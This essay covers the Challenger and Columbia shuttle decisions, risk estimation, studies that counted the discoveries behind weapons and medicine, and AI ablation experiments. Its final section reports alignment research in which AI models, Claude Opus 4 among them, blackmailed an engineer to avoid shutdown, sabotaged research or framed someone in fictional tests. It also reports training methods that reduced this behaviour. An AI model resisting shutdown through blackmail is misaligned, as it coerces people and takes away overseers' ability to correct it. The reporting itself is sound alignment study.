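Thiokol first learned in 1977 that pressure opened the joint, when its engineers filled a steel case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Their calculations had shown that the joint would close. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two memos for his superiors in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

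In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a backup, although it noted in the same entry that nobody could verify that the second ring would work once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, and three months later it waived the rule that required a backup. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

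Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Gas first damaged a ring on the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. As more damage appeared, engineers calculated how much of a ring could be lost before it failed to seal, and managers accepted damage within that limit. On a flight in January 1985, for example, gas eroded a ring a third of the way to its centre. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut all the way to the centre, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three".

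The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected the phrase "safety factor" in his appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack. Nobody understood why the O-ring damage was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next one.

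A leak check on the joint probably made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings, and NASA raised the pressure because it feared the putty could hide a faulty ring. The higher pressure seems to have blown small holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The booster joints had problems on 1 of the 7 flights tested at 50 pounds per square inch, and on more than half of the 15 tested at 200. Engineers at both organisations suspected the leak check by spring 1984.

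In July 1985, after gas had eroded a backup ring on another joint, Marshall put a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed Marshall's booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. The two senior officials above Marshall in the launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. That evening they joined a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, advised against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

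Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that after the flight at 53°F he had found jet-black soot between the rings. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he could not.

That exchange compared two flights that both had damage, but including the flights without damage made the pattern clear. According to the Rogers Commission, rings in the booster joints were damaged on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch, of which there had been three before Challenger. If temperature made no difference, the three coldest flights would all have been among the seven with damage only about 2% of the time. Both sides already had this data, and it was fairly strong evidence that temperature mattered, though it was little help in predicting how a joint would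 behave at 28°F, far below the temperature of any earlier flight.

Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he may have asked whether he should wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

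Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used sketches and photographs to argue against launching until they felt nobody was listening. The most senior manager in the room, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

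Lund told the Rogers Commission that the burden of proof had switched that evening. Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready, he said, but this time "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The Commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. The launch director and the programme's top officials did not hear about the argument until after the accident.

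### Columbia: from foam to re-entry

NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third ring and heaters, and flew 87 more missions without losing a crew. Then a different part failed, the foam insulation on the external tank, which was meant to keep the propellants cold and stop ice from forming. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia took off, a large piece of foam broke away near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter's nose. The air slowed the foam sharply, and the orbiter's wing ran into it.

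The piece of foam weighed roughly three-quarters of a kilogram. It was 53 to 69 centimetres long and struck the left wing at more than 640 kilometres an hour, according to a case study by NASA (2013). The front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon panels that could withstand the heat of re-entry. The foam hit the eighth panel, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the impact broke it. The hole did no harm in orbit, and the crew worked for two weeks without knowing about it. When the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air flowed through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium frame from inside. Columbia broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died.

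The Board had a similar piece of foam fired at a panel, and it punched a hole about 40 centimetres across. Many people had doubted that such light foam could break one.

The original design rules required the tank to shed no debris. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the orbiter's heat protection only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from waist height. The foam hit Columbia with more than a million times that energy. Debris had damaged the orbiter since the first flight in 1981, after which technicians replaced more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Foam had come off the same spot on at least six earlier flights. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of foam dented one of the boosters. Managers asked engineers to find the cause but let flights continue, and the deadline was moved to after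 Columbia's launch.

Engineers saw the impact on film the day after the launch, but the pictures were too poor to show any damage. Over the next few days NASA engineers or managers made three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. Senior managers looked for a formal requirement for the images, found none, and called off the approach to the Defense Department. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. The engineers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, because they had to show that the images were needed before they could get them, and they could not show that the wing was damaged without them.

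The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the information available during the flight was enough to work out what damage the foam had caused. If managers had known this early in the flight, NASA might have sent the orbiter Atlantis, which was already being prepared for launch, to bring the crew home. The Board considered this risky but feasible.

### How far apart the estimates were

Before Challenger, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

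The two groups also disagreed about individual parts. Engineers at the main engines' manufacturer thought the engines would cause a failure once in 10,000 flights. NASA's engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of about 2,900 earlier flights, or 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might reduce that to slightly below 1 in 100. At 1 in 100 each, the two boosters alone would destroy a Shuttle about once in 50 flights.

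NASA had largely stopped making numerical risk estimates after getting pessimistic ones for Apollo. When its officials defended their low estimate of the Shuttle's risk, they wrote that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Near the end of the programme, NASA's safety office in Houston re-estimated the risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how the office combined 30 years of flight experience with the programme's latest probabilistic risk assessment to calculate what the risk had been at important points, starting with the first launch. The table compares the office's figures for the early flights, taken from a press report on collectSPACE, with the earlier estimates and the final record.

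| Source | Chance of losing the vehicle per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA's managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| Later assessment, first 9 flights | 1 in 9 |
| Later assessment, next 16 flights | 1 in 10 |
| Record over 135 flights (2 losses) | 1 in 68 |

The engineers' estimate of the risk was much more accurate than the managers', but according to the later assessment, even the engineers had underestimated the danger of the early flights about tenfold. People who add up the risks of a system can include only the faults they know about and take seriously.

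The later figures are also estimates, made by people who knew how both accidents had happened. If they are right, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 safely. It lost one, on the 25th, which is a little lucky but not implausible. The overall record is too short to give a precise rate, since two losses in 135 flights are consistent with anything from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. They are not consistent with 1 in 100,000, because the chance of two or more losses would then have been about one in a million.

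### Why 24 successes proved so little

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she attributed it to what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the design as normal. In her account, engineers and managers formally recognised a sign of danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. When the shuttle returned safely, the same damage became easier to accept the next time. Vaughan thought the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was safe, whereas the Commission stressed waived constraints and pressure from a customer.

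Feynman had noticed standards slipping in the same way for the main engines. At first, NASA allowed an engine to run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. By 1986 it was certifying some turbine blades for 1,375 seconds, even though inspectors had already found cracks at that running time. The group that checked the Shuttle's software had kept its standards. It treated any error that turned up in final testing as very serious, and found only about six such errors. Software is easier to test than a booster because a failed test destroys nothing, so the difference may be due as much to the technology as to the people.

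How much a safe return should reassure anyone is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose each flight fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives such a run at least a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n successes and no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the 24 flights before Challenger, that limit is about 1 in 8. The record did not show that the risk was that high, but it could not rule it out, and the later estimate of 1 in 10 is below the limit. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 in this way would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

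Those 24 successes also did little to settle the dispute between managers and engineers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and almost 100% at the managers' figure, so the successes were only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right. The failure that followed was 1,000 times as likely at the engineers' figure as at the managers'.

Even the rule of three was too optimistic here, because it assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. No Shuttle had flown with a joint colder than 53°F, so NASA had no successes to count for a launch at 28°F. In a series system, a safe return shows only that every part worked that day, not how close any of them came to failing. The soot and damaged rings did show that the joints had come close to failing, but NASA's reviews classified them as acceptable risk.

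### Rival explanations

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity. A Shuttle launch was tightly coupled, but Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because a single known part had failed after engineers had warned about it. He blamed managers under pressure to launch. Columbia fits his theory slightly better, since one element damaged another in a way the design rules prohibited. But foam had been hitting orbiters for more than 20 years, so the danger was not unforeseen.

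Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, studied "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, which had far fewer accidents than their dangers suggested. They and later writers credited this to habits such as treating small faults as warnings and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. NASA did nearly the opposite before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The Columbia board made a similar comparison, holding up the US Navy's nuclear submarine programmes as a model.

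Researchers picked these organisations because they had good records, so it is hard to know whether their habits caused those records. Carrier crews and air traffic controllers also get thousands of chances a month to practise and learn, while the Shuttle flew nine times in its busiest year. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and found many more close calls than the optimistic theory had led him to expect.

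Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, questions whether accidents come mainly from parts that break. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety depends on controlling how parts, people and organisations interact, and that a system can fail even when every part meets its specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its sensors probably detected the jolt of its legs unfolding, and the software, as specified, treated this signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up.

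Leveson's account of Challenger includes the O-ring, the bending steel, the leak check, the reclassified backup ring and a safety staff too weak to stop a launch. Columbia's external tank delivered its propellant perfectly, but foam that broke off it damaged the wing. Multiplying the reliability of the tank by that of the orbiter would have missed this risk, unless the estimate also included the chance of debris from the tank hitting the orbiter. Leveson's approach can describe almost any accident, though, so it is more useful for finding weak points than for predicting which one will fail.

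The loss of Columbia suggests that NASA's problem was larger than the one bad seal that destroyed Challenger. Engineers fixed the seal and it caused no further loss, but managers went on accepting damage that the design did not allow, and Columbia was lost when a different part failed. NASA then removed the foam where it had broken off and inspected the heat protection in orbit. All 22 remaining flights returned safely. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 7 per flight, so it can't show whether the organisation had changed or whether the repairs and inspections were enough.

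### What accident inquiries cannot show

Investigators study flights that ended badly. They can trace every ignored warning before Challenger, but they did not count how often engineers had objected before other flights, been overruled, and seen the vehicle return safely. Without that number, nobody can say how strong a warning Boisjoly's objection would have seemed the night before the launch. The Columbia board counted 4,222 items on the Shuttle whose failure could destroy it, including some with backups, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. The seal and the foam were two entries among those thousands, and they stand out only in hindsight.

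Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the events before it look clearer than they were. At the hearings, Feynman suggested to Boisjoly that he could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of the six booster joints did not. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, which may well be right but cannot be confirmed.

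Two inquiries into the Challenger accident also disagreed about its underlying cause. The Rogers Commission emphasised a flawed decision process and poor communication. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work in 1986, thought the deeper problem was that senior people at NASA and its contractors had shown poor technical judgement for years. They had known of the faulty joint and not fixed it, and better communication would not necessarily have changed that.

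Near misses usually get less attention than accidents. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris from a booster damaged more than 700 tiles on Atlantis and knocked one off. The commander, Robert Gibson, saw the damage through a camera in orbit and thought the crew would die. The missing tile happened to cover a thick metal plate that held an antenna, and the plate survived the heat. Atlantis landed safely, so no presidential commission studied the flight, and NASA kept flying shuttles for 14 more years before debris destroyed Columbia.

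## Studies that counted the discoveries behind working technologies

In the 1960s, American researchers began tracing working technologies back to the discoveries behind them. They asked how many discoveries each technology needed and what kind they were, whereas the dispute over sole inventors is about who deserves credit for a discovery. They hoped to replace anecdotes with counts, since anyone can support a theory of progress by picking a suitable example, such as X-rays or the Moon landing.

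### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and some members of Congress questioned what the money had achieved. The department responded with a study called Project Hindsight. Its director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, presented the results in *Project Hindsight* (1969), a report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

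His teams, mostly the department's own scientists and engineers, studied 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a radar, a cargo plane, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. Where they could, they compared each one with older equipment that did the same job and looked for science or technology that the older version lacked. Then they asked the designers where each new feature had come from. If the designers named a document or a person, the team kept tracing the idea back from there until it reached whoever had it first. Each team had about three months.

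They counted "research or exploratory development events", or research events for short. An event began with a new idea and ended when somebody first showed that it could work. For example, an analysis showing that a gas-lubricated bearing was feasible would count, but developing a prototype gyroscope that used the bearing would not. Ordinary engineering with known methods did not count either.

For most of the systems, the teams found about 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945. They had time to examine only some of these closely, and ended up with 710 across all the systems. Almost no contribution, or small group of contributions, accounted for much of any system's improvement. *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science* by Sherwin and Isenson, attributed the gains largely to "the synergistic effect of a large number of scientific and technological innovations", meaning that the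 advances achieved more together than they would have separately. Only about 10% of those innovations had existed when engineers designed the older equipment.

More sophisticated equipment drew on more events. Five to seven events made the new howitzer light enough for a helicopter to carry and gave it about 40% more range. A roughly comparable improvement to the Minuteman missile took about 50. More than 100 events contributed to a sea mine about ten times as effective as its predecessor.

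Isenson classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. By science he meant the study of natural phenomena, while technology covered new materials, devices and manufacturing methods, as well as the measurements designers needed. Even the science usually had a practical aim, since researchers were responding to a known problem in 98% of the science events. Recent science had suggested a fundamentally new way of doing something in only two cases: the transistor and other solid-state devices, and the thermal battery.

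The teams also recorded when each event happened. About two-thirds came before anyone began designing the equipment, but 41% came after development had started for the Lance missile, and 60% for Minuteman II. Officials had approved at least three of the programmes, including Lance, after being assured that the necessary knowledge was already available. Similarly, Manhattan Project scientists kept discovering new physics while working on the project's plants and bomb designs.

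### How far back to look

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of America's basic research, did not welcome the 9% figure and commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES. Researchers at the IIT Research Institute in Chicago traced the origins of five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in frozen gas for study.

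Isenson's teams had mostly ignored anything before 1945, although they accepted some science from as early as 1935. The TRACES researchers set no such limit. They classified about 70% of the events as "non-mission" research, done to gain knowledge without special regard for its use. About 20% were research aimed at a particular application, and about 10% were development work.

The dates in TRACES show how much a study's count depends on how far back it looks. Of the non-mission events, 70% happened at least 20 years before the innovation appeared, and 85% at least 10 years before. For mission-oriented research, the figures were 38% and 62%. The table shows what the researchers would have counted if they had looked back only 20 or 10 years, assuming 100 events in all and that all the development work fell in the last ten years.

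| Period counted | Non-mission events | Mission-oriented events | Development events | Non-mission share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| Last 20 years | 21 | 12.4 | 10 | 48% |
| Last 10 years | 10.5 | 7.6 | 10 | 37% |

A 20-year limit would therefore have greatly reduced the non-mission share, but still left it far above 9%. Most of the gap between the two studies must come from something else.

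The two studies probably disagree partly because their definitions differed. If a chemist made a new material out of curiosity, the TRACES researchers could call it non-mission research, while Isenson's teams would have called it technology. The TRACES researchers also stopped counting when an innovation first appeared, which left out the late engineering advances that were common in Hindsight. The choice of technologies probably mattered too. TRACES included the electron microscope and matrix isolation, which are tools for scientists, and scientists might be expected to draw more on basic research than the designers of a howitzer, one of the weapons in Hindsight.

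Any limit on how far back to trace a technology's origins is arbitrary. The weapons designers constantly used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but Isenson's teams counted neither as an event. Isenson accepted that nobody would probably have invented the transistor without understanding wave mechanics, and he warned readers not to use his figures to judge the value of basic science as a whole. The number of events per system generally falls towards the early years of the period, which supports his time limit because it suggests that the teams did not miss many earlier events. But older events are also harder to trace, which may explain part of the decline.

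A short time limit gives a rough idea of how much a new project must still discover, while a long one shows how much it depends on earlier discoveries.

### Ten advances in heart and lung medicine

The physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps thought both sides of the argument over basic research relied too much on favourite examples. They published an early account of their own study in *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974) and the main results in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976).

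Comroe and Dripps asked doctors to choose the most important advances in treating heart and lung disease since the 1940s. The ten chosen included heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure, intensive care units and the prevention of polio, which can paralyse the muscles used for breathing. Comroe and Dripps then identified 137 "bodies of knowledge" that doctors had needed before these advances were possible. They examined about 4,000 scientific articles, narrowed these to about 2,500, and picked out 529 as key with the help of 140 consultants. To qualify, an article had to have been essential to one of the advances or to have greatly sped it up. They excluded articles that had done neither, even those that had won their authors a Nobel Prize.

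About 62% of the key articles reported basic research, meaning research into how the body or a disease works. In 41% of them, the scientists were not thinking about a clinical problem.

The bodies of knowledge distinguish the two patterns of success better than the percentages do. Surgeons could make patients unconscious with ether from 1846, but nobody operated successfully inside a heart while a machine did the work of the heart and lungs until 1953. Doctors first had to learn to diagnose heart defects precisely, match blood types, stop blood from clotting in the machine, prevent infection and restart the heart. The discovery of anaesthesia removed a main obstacle to simpler operations, but a heart patient could still die if any one of the other steps went wrong.

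The percentages have held up less well. Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason, in *Basic Research and Health* (2003), used citation counts to study advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, and classed only between 2% and 21% of the underlying research as basic. Because they studied a different branch of medicine with a different method, their result does not refute the earlier one, but it suggests that the figure depends heavily on who classifies the articles and how.

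### Counting decisions as well as discoveries

Almost 40 years after Hindsight, the US Army's head of science and technology asked for a similar study of modern weapons. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) summarised the results for the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. It counted 134 "critical technology events", with 55 for the Abrams, 44 for the Apache and 35 for the two missiles.

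These events were broader than Isenson's because they included management decisions that had a major effect, such as choosing a gas turbine over a diesel engine for the Abrams, and could include concepts that the Army never used in the finished weapon. Hindsight involved more than 100 people, while the new study had three authors, who did not try to record every technical advance. The total of 134 is therefore hard to compare with the 710.

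Lyons and colleagues also compared each weapon only with its immediate predecessor. They pointed out that a history of the tank's infrared sights could have gone back to early quantum theory, with critical events all along the way. But most of those events would have revealed little about what the Army had to do to build a better tank.

The most useful finding of the four studies concerns systems integration, which none of them properly counted. Lyons and colleagues had not set out to study it, but it kept coming up, and they concluded that it was as important as developing the component technologies. Engineers had to make every subsystem fit and work with all the others while trading off cost, weight and performance. Isenson had not examined how managers put their systems together. Joining two working parts can take years without anybody having a new idea, and in that case it adds nothing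 to a count of discoveries, so such counts understate how much work a systems-integration success takes, even when the number of events is large.

### Does every event count the same?

Isenson gave every event the same weight, so the invention of the transistor counted no more than a new way of welding aluminium. Karl Kreilkamp criticised this weighting in *Hindsight and the Real World of Science Policy* (1971), and his criticism remains the most serious objection to the conclusions drawn from Hindsight's numbers.

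The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had anticipated this objection. Isenson imagined the guidance computer of a long-range missile with transistors but none of the other advances. It would have large, leaky capacitors and transformers with huge iron cores, and it would run on lead batteries or a generator with its own engine. The transistor would be of little use in such a machine. He argued that because each advance depended on the others, all of them had essentially equal value within a single weapon.

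This series-system reasoning is correct but incomplete, because parts that are equally necessary may differ greatly in how hard they are to replace. If one laboratory had failed to make a small capacitor, another might have managed it a year later. Without transistors, engineers would have had to go back to vacuum tubes, and no improvement in capacitors could have made up for that.

Isenson's teams recorded that each event had contributed, but they did not establish that it was necessary. Researchers can test whether a component of an AI system is necessary by ablation, which means removing it and measuring how much worse the system performs. The same test is impossible for Minuteman II, because nobody could develop it again with one of its 50 events removed.

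A 1973 follow-up to TRACES, done by the Battelle research institute for the NSF, tried to weight events by separating "decisive" ones from those that were merely significant. Non-mission research accounted for a much smaller share of the decisive events than of the significant ones. Calling an event decisive is still a judgement, but the result shows that weighting events can change how much credit non-mission research gets.

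Isenson's own results also suggest that some work mattered far more than the rest. Many of the weapons relied on four clusters of scientific work: information and filter theory (extracting signals from noise), parts for inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors and the miniature electronics that went with them. Most of this research was not done for any particular weapon, although the people who guided it knew a great deal about the problems that weapons designers faced. Isenson also believed that more than 80% of the 710 events had at least three uses outside the systems he studied.

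The clusters make it harder to read Hindsight as a story of many small advances. A single missile drew on dozens of modest improvements, most of them in established fields, but across military technology as a whole, a few new fields made many weapons possible at once. The count is in the hundreds if the unit is the individual improvement and four if it is the cluster. None of the four clusters was a single discovery, though. For example, no one observation led to rocket engines and propellants the way a glowing screen led Röntgen to X-rays.

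A few of the individual ideas also turned out to be important. Isenson described researchers whose colleagues knew about their approach and disagreed sharply about whether it was worth pursuing. These researchers left and found funding elsewhere, and in at least four cases the idea eventually produced a dominant technology. Isenson concluded that the government should keep several independent sources of research funding, which makes sense if a rejected idea occasionally turns out to be the best one.

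Isenson's choice of equipment also made small advances more likely to dominate. He preferred systems with a comparable predecessor so that the teams could measure improvement. An entirely new kind of weapon has no predecessor, so this method tends to exclude the most dramatic discoveries. Isenson accepted that the rule would probably not hold for the first atomic bomb, which he attributed to a small number of very important events involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists. But the Manhattan Project still had much to discover after fission, so even the bomb is only a partial exception.

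### Who did the counting

All the studies relied on experts to decide which past work had mattered. To test how closely experts would agree, Isenson had two teams separately study the Mark 46 torpedo. One team examined almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's events. The two lists also nearly matched on who had paid for the research, what it had cost and which laboratories had done it.

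The overlap can also be used to estimate how many events both teams missed. Suppose the smaller team found 100 events and the larger one found 140, with 90 in common. Biologists use similar overlaps to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. If the teams had worked independently, the estimated total would be

140 × 100 / 90 ≈ 156.

On that estimate, the larger team found about 90% of the events. But Isenson thought it had found less than 70%, which would put the total above 200. The two estimates could be roughly reconciled if the teams were not independent. They used the same method and probably asked many of the same people, so they would tend to find the same conspicuous events and miss the same obscure ones. Their agreement is good evidence that the method gives consistent results, but much weaker evidence that it finds all the events.

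The experts' employers also had a stake in the answer. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported that the Defense Department had paid directly for 85% of the events and defence companies for another 9%, although the department had provided only about $10 billion of the $16 billion the country spent on such research. This finding gave the department a strong argument for keeping its budget. The NSF, which funds basic research, published a study that found basic research to be the main source of innovation, and two medical scientists found that medicine owed a great deal to research like theirs.

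Some of this may be accurate, since weapons research ought to produce more of the ideas in weapons than other research does. Isenson knew that his staff might favour their own laboratories, but he had evidence of a bias in the opposite direction. The team that studied Minuteman II found that companies produced records of their contributions more quickly than government laboratories did, because they had a commercial motive. Still, no sponsor published a result that weakened the case for its own budget.

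### Only the technologies that worked

Each of these studies began with a technology that had succeeded. Isenson acknowledged that he had no control group, but he argued that failure was hard to define. His example was the Navaho, a long-range missile that never entered service. Its development produced a great deal of technology that engineers later used in other weapons, so it was not obvious that the research had failed.

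That is a fair point about research, but it does not help explain why projects succeed. If a typical failed weapon also drew on 100 to 150 recent advances, having many advances would not distinguish successes from failures. A list of successful weapons also cannot show how often projects failed because they lacked one crucial advance and how often they failed because engineers could not make the parts work together.

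The number of events is also a poor measure of how risky a project was. Suppose a technology needed 100 independent advances, and researchers had a 99% chance of achieving each one. If none had an alternative, the chance of achieving all 100 would be about 37%. If each had one independent alternative that was just as likely to work, the chance would be (1 − 0.01²)^100, or about 99%. A team that traced the finished technology would count 100 events in both cases, because it would see only the alternatives that people had used.

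For the same reason, a count cannot show whether one discovery was indispensable. Two technologies might each draw on 100 events. In the first, engineers could have replaced any missing event within a few months. In the second, they could have replaced 99 of them that quickly, but the last would have taken another 20 years. The second is close to a single-discovery success, even though the counts are the same.

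Historians can look for signs of that difference. If several groups reached an idea at about the same time, as happened with public-key cryptography, any one group's work was probably easy to replace. If work stalled for years until someone found a particular step, as work on purifying penicillin did in the 1930s, that step was probably hard to replace. Isenson's teams recorded the date of each event and who was responsible. The dates could have helped them look for such delays, but they used them mainly to compare the timing of research with the start of weapons development.

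## Experiments on AI systems: single techniques and combinations

Counting discoveries cannot show whether any one of them was necessary, but AI researchers can often find out by ablation, which means training a system again without one of its parts.

### What an ablation measures

A clear example is Rainbow, an agent that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2017 to play Atari video games. They added six separately published improvements to an existing agent called DQN. DQN's median score across 57 games was 79% of a human tester's, and Rainbow's was 223%.

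The team then retrained Rainbow without each of its six improvements in turn. Two improvements mattered most to the median score. One made the agent practise more on the moments it had predicted worst, and the other made it judge a move by the rewards over several later steps. Removing double Q-learning, a correction for over-optimistic predictions, made hardly any difference, although adding it to the original DQN had raised that agent's score from 79% to 117%. The researchers suspected that another part of Rainbow was already holding the predictions down.

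An ablation measures what a component adds when all the others are present. If two safeguards catch the same faults, removing either one changes nothing, and a researcher who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that the system needed neither. In a series system, removing any part stops the system, so each part appears responsible for all of the system's performance. Removing parts in pairs helps to tell the two cases apart, but the number of tests grows quickly. Six components have 15 pairs and 64 possible versions of the system.

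### One change in training

Alignment researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by doing something wrong, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the 2026 work.

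Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's safety training had left a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test gave the model tools and let it act by itself. In situations the training didn't cover, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned earlier from large amounts of text, including science fiction about rogue AI. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

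The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on thousands of scenarios like those in the test, with the AI refusing to misbehave every time. That helped surprisingly little. Then they had the AI in the examples reason about its ethics and values as it refused, which helped much more. Finally, they tried something quite different, training the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). A token is a word or part of a word.

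| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, AI refuses | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On these tests the last two methods look equally good, apart from the 28-fold difference in data. But in a separate audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The blackmail test alone would have given Anthropic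 no reason to prefer the better method.

Kutasov and colleagues then tested the process that had produced the advice by removing steps from it. The process had six steps, in which Claude wrote a scenario, drafted and improved the person's question, answered it, and finally rewrote the answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the step that improved the question, misbehaviour was 2%, a difference from the full process small enough to be chance. Without the final rewriting it was 19%, close to the 22% of a model with no such training, so nearly the whole benefit depended on that step.

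This is the closest these experiments come to a single-discovery success. The idea needed few resources, it fitted Anthropic's existing training methods, and a test quickly confirmed it. But the ablation covered only some of the steps. Claude needed generated answers to rewrite, so the earlier steps were also necessary, and they look unimportant only because nobody can measure the rewriting without them. The remedy also addressed only one family of failures. Kutasov and colleagues do not think it would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

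### Improvements that add up

Besides the advice, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these texts reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many just described difficult conversations. Adding tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the task. The gains persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the improvements from the different methods were cumulative.

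Methods whose effects stack are unlike the parts of a rocket, because the rest still work if one is left out. Suppose each method cut the rate of misbehaviour to a third, whatever the others did. Two of them would bring a rate of 65% down to about 7%, and three to about 2%. Leaving one out would triple the rate. That is closer to the many modest advances in Project Hindsight than to a Moon landing, though a weapon missing some of its advances might not work at all.

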